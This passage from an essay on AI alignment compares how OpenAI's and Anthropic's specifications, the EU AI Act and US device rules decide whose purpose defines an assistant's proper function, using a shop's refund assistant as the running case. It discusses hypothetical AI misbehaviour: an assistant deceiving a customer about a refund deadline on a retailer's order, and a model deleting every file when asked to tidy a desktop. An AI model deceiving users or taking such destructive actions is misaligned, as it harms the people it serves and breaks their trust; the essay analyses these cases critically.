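A single user's purposes can also conflict. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI considers a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The company wants the model to raise such considerations when appropriate, but not to treat a guess about what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Her current request therefore takes priority over what she might prefer later.

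Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't show what to do when considerations conflict. If he is right, the ranking may not clearly settle some of the cases where people most need an answer.

OpenAI also rewrote its list of what can go wrong, and the change is relevant to whether misalignment is malfunction. The 2025 list separated misaligned goals, such as deleting every file when a user asks for a tidier desktop, from errors in execution, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. According to Mowshowitz, the new list groups both as failures that originate with the model, separate from harmful instructions and manipulation by third parties. He would prefer to separate misaligned goals from errors, as Carlsmith does.

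### Protections that an operator cannot remove

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues also rank the parties roughly by trust, with Anthropic first, then operators, then users, though this is not a strict hierarchy. An operator can restrict Claude to certain topics or give it another name, but it can't turn Claude against the users it is talking to.

Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude's designers want it to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that users can look for help elsewhere. The designers also want it to give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. An operator cannot make it manipulate users against their interests, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

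These protections help the airline passenger who wants to know about delays. Claude can follow the airline's instruction not to discuss the weather, but it should tell her it can't discuss the subject, so she can look up the forecast herself.

An instruction to misstate a refund deadline is different, because it would use Claude to deceive a customer against her interests. Under this ranking, the refund assistant's answer would be a malfunction even if the retailer had explicitly ordered it and no law forbade it.

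Anthropic and OpenAI would also treat Fred differently. Askell and colleagues allow an operator to keep the identity of the underlying model confidential, but want Claude to decline to answer rather than pretend. A model that knows what it is and answers "I'm not sure" is therefore functioning properly under OpenAI's 2025 rules but failing under Anthropic's.

Because of protections like these, whether the operator or the user takes priority depends on what the conflict is about. The operator's wishes come first on which topics to discuss, but they don't override the user's interest in not being deceived.

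### Who does the ranking

OpenAI generally places operators above users, and anyone can look up this ranking. To say that a model malfunctioned by OpenAI's ranking is therefore to make a descriptive claim, at least where the rules are clear. Someone can accept every report of malfunction that relies on the ranking and still reject the evaluative claim that OpenAI ought to place operators above users.

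OpenAI explains its choice by saying it trusts that operators who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive in an open market. That is reasonable for recipe apps, because someone who finds one irritating can download another. Competition does less to protect the woman with the kettle. She had already paid the shop before she used its assistant, and no other shop owed her a refund. She also left the chat satisfied, so she had no reason to shop elsewhere.

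A lab's ranking is part of what the lab intends, so judging the refund assistant by that ranking still means judging it by the designer's intention, even though the designer has delegated some decisions to operators and users. The ranking is a sensible way to fill in that intention, but it can't show that the designer's intention should come first. The retailer could write a ranking with itself at the top, and a consumers' association could write a different one.

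### Intended purpose in law

The law can rank the intentions of designers, operators and users by a rule that no single party wrote. The EU's AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is usually the designer. The Act calls a business that uses the system a deployer.

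The definition gives priority to the provider's purpose, but relies on what the provider has put on record. A published purpose therefore counts for more than a private one, as it does on the ICE theory.

The Act also defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Makers of high-risk systems must consider it when they assess risks, much as carmakers do under ISO 21448.

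A deployer can also legally become the provider. Suppose a provider sells a chatbot for drafting emails, and a recruitment agency uses it to reject job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act. By changing the chatbot's purpose, the agency would take on the provider's legal duties and the authority to say what the system is for. This resembles Scheele's view that proper functions depend partly on whom people hold responsible.

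*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* uses theories of artifacts to interpret these rules. On its reading, the assessment that a high-risk system must pass before sale fixes what the system is for and what counts as working properly. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

The paper illustrates this with a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system on new patients for about a month. It also adds a new kind of explanation and constraints to make the results fairer to older people. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. The system's accuracy stays stable. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but many clinicians think it is substantially different and needs reassessment.

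On the paper's account, the clinicians are probably right, because the additions changed the standard for working properly, unless the original documents had allowed for those changes. The old standard alone therefore doesn't seem enough to settle whether the updated system is malfunctioning. The parties first have to agree on which system they are judging.

Parties can also disagree about a purpose they would describe in the same words. In the paper's other example, a vendor offers two face-recognition systems for border control at airports. They are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs much more. The vendor and the authorities agree that the systems are for identifying people. But the authorities regard them as the same system for their purposes, since passengers have to queue anyway, while the vendor says the extra speed makes the expensive one a different product.

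The paper recommends that providers state intended purposes in more precise and testable terms. For a shop's AI assistant, "give the correct refund deadline even when the customer has it wrong" would be much easier to test than "be helpful".

American rules for medical devices allow wider evidence of intended use. They define it by the *objective intent* of the people legally responsible for a device's labelling, which regulators can infer from what those people say, how the device is designed and the circumstances in which they distribute it. If a company labels its heart-rate software as a fitness aid but its sales staff tell clinics that it detects irregular heartbeats, detecting them can be an intended use. However, an approved device doesn't gain a new intended use merely because the company selling it knows that doctors use it in another way. Users therefore can't change a device's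 intended use by themselves, however many there are.

An inspector can apply these definitions without agreeing with the lawmakers' choice of whose purpose comes first, although "reasonably foreseeable" leaves some room for judgement. Someone who thinks patients' needs should define what a medical device is for could accept all the inspector's findings and still want a different law.

### What the parties have in common

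One could try to avoid ranking anyone by judging the assistant only by what the lab, the retailer and the customer all wanted. Dennett's condition that the intentions behind a device be shared suggests this approach, but it can mean two different things. Consider four replies that the refund assistant could have given, supposing that a replacement kettle costs the retailer much less than a refund:

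| Reply | Lab accepts it | Retailer accepts it | Customer accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are too late for a refund." | No | Yes | No |
| "You can have a full refund." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You can have a full refund, or a new kettle tomorrow." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recipe for leek soup | No | No | No |

Suppose the assistant malfunctions only when it fails a requirement that all three parties share. The soup recipe is then a malfunction, but the false answer about the refund isn't, because the retailer didn't mind it. Any party can remove a requirement by not caring about it. If a swindler doesn't want his chatbot to be honest with pensioners, honesty isn't a shared requirement, and the chatbot would count as working properly when it deceives them.

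If the assistant instead has to satisfy everyone at once, the false answer is a malfunction, but so is the plain truth in the second row, merely because the retailer dislikes paying. Only the offer of a refund or a new kettle succeeds. This standard has some appeal, since people's purposes are often compatible and a good employee would look for a reply that serves them all.

But sometimes no reply will satisfy everyone. If the customer has already bought another kettle and only wants her money back, and the shop only wants to keep the money, the assistant can't satisfy both, so it malfunctions whatever it does. But if we follow Baker and require that a function be possible to perform, the assistant can't malfunction in that conversation, even if it lies.

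Either version gives descriptive verdicts once somebody has listed the parties, but the verdicts depend heavily on who is listed. If the swindler is included, his chatbot isn't defective for lying. The obvious reason to exclude him, that he is trying to rob people, is a moral one. The kettle's manufacturer and the shop's other customers also have some interest in what the assistant says about refunds, and their intentions alone don't determine whether they should be listed.

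### No definite function

The remaining response is to accept that the refund assistant had several purposes and that no further fact makes one of them its function. Dennett's view supports this when two or more interpretations of a device are equally well founded. This response stays descriptive, because saying that a question has no answer is not a moral judgement.

Some verdicts can still be definite when the parties intend different functions. One could say that a reply is definitely a malfunction if it fails every party, definitely not one if it satisfies every party, and indefinite otherwise. The soup recipe is then definitely a malfunction, and the offer of a refund or a new kettle definitely isn't. The false answer and the plain truth are both indefinite.

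This rule is cautious, but it yields no verdict whenever the parties disagree, and disagreement is often why someone asks whether a system is misaligned. Companies could also exploit it. A retailer that feared a finding of malfunction could give its assistant an instruction that contradicted the lab's specification, then argue that the assistant had no definite function and so could not have malfunctioned.

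The customer might still get her money back, because her claim against the shop depends on its ninety-day policy and the date on her receipt, not on what the assistant was for.
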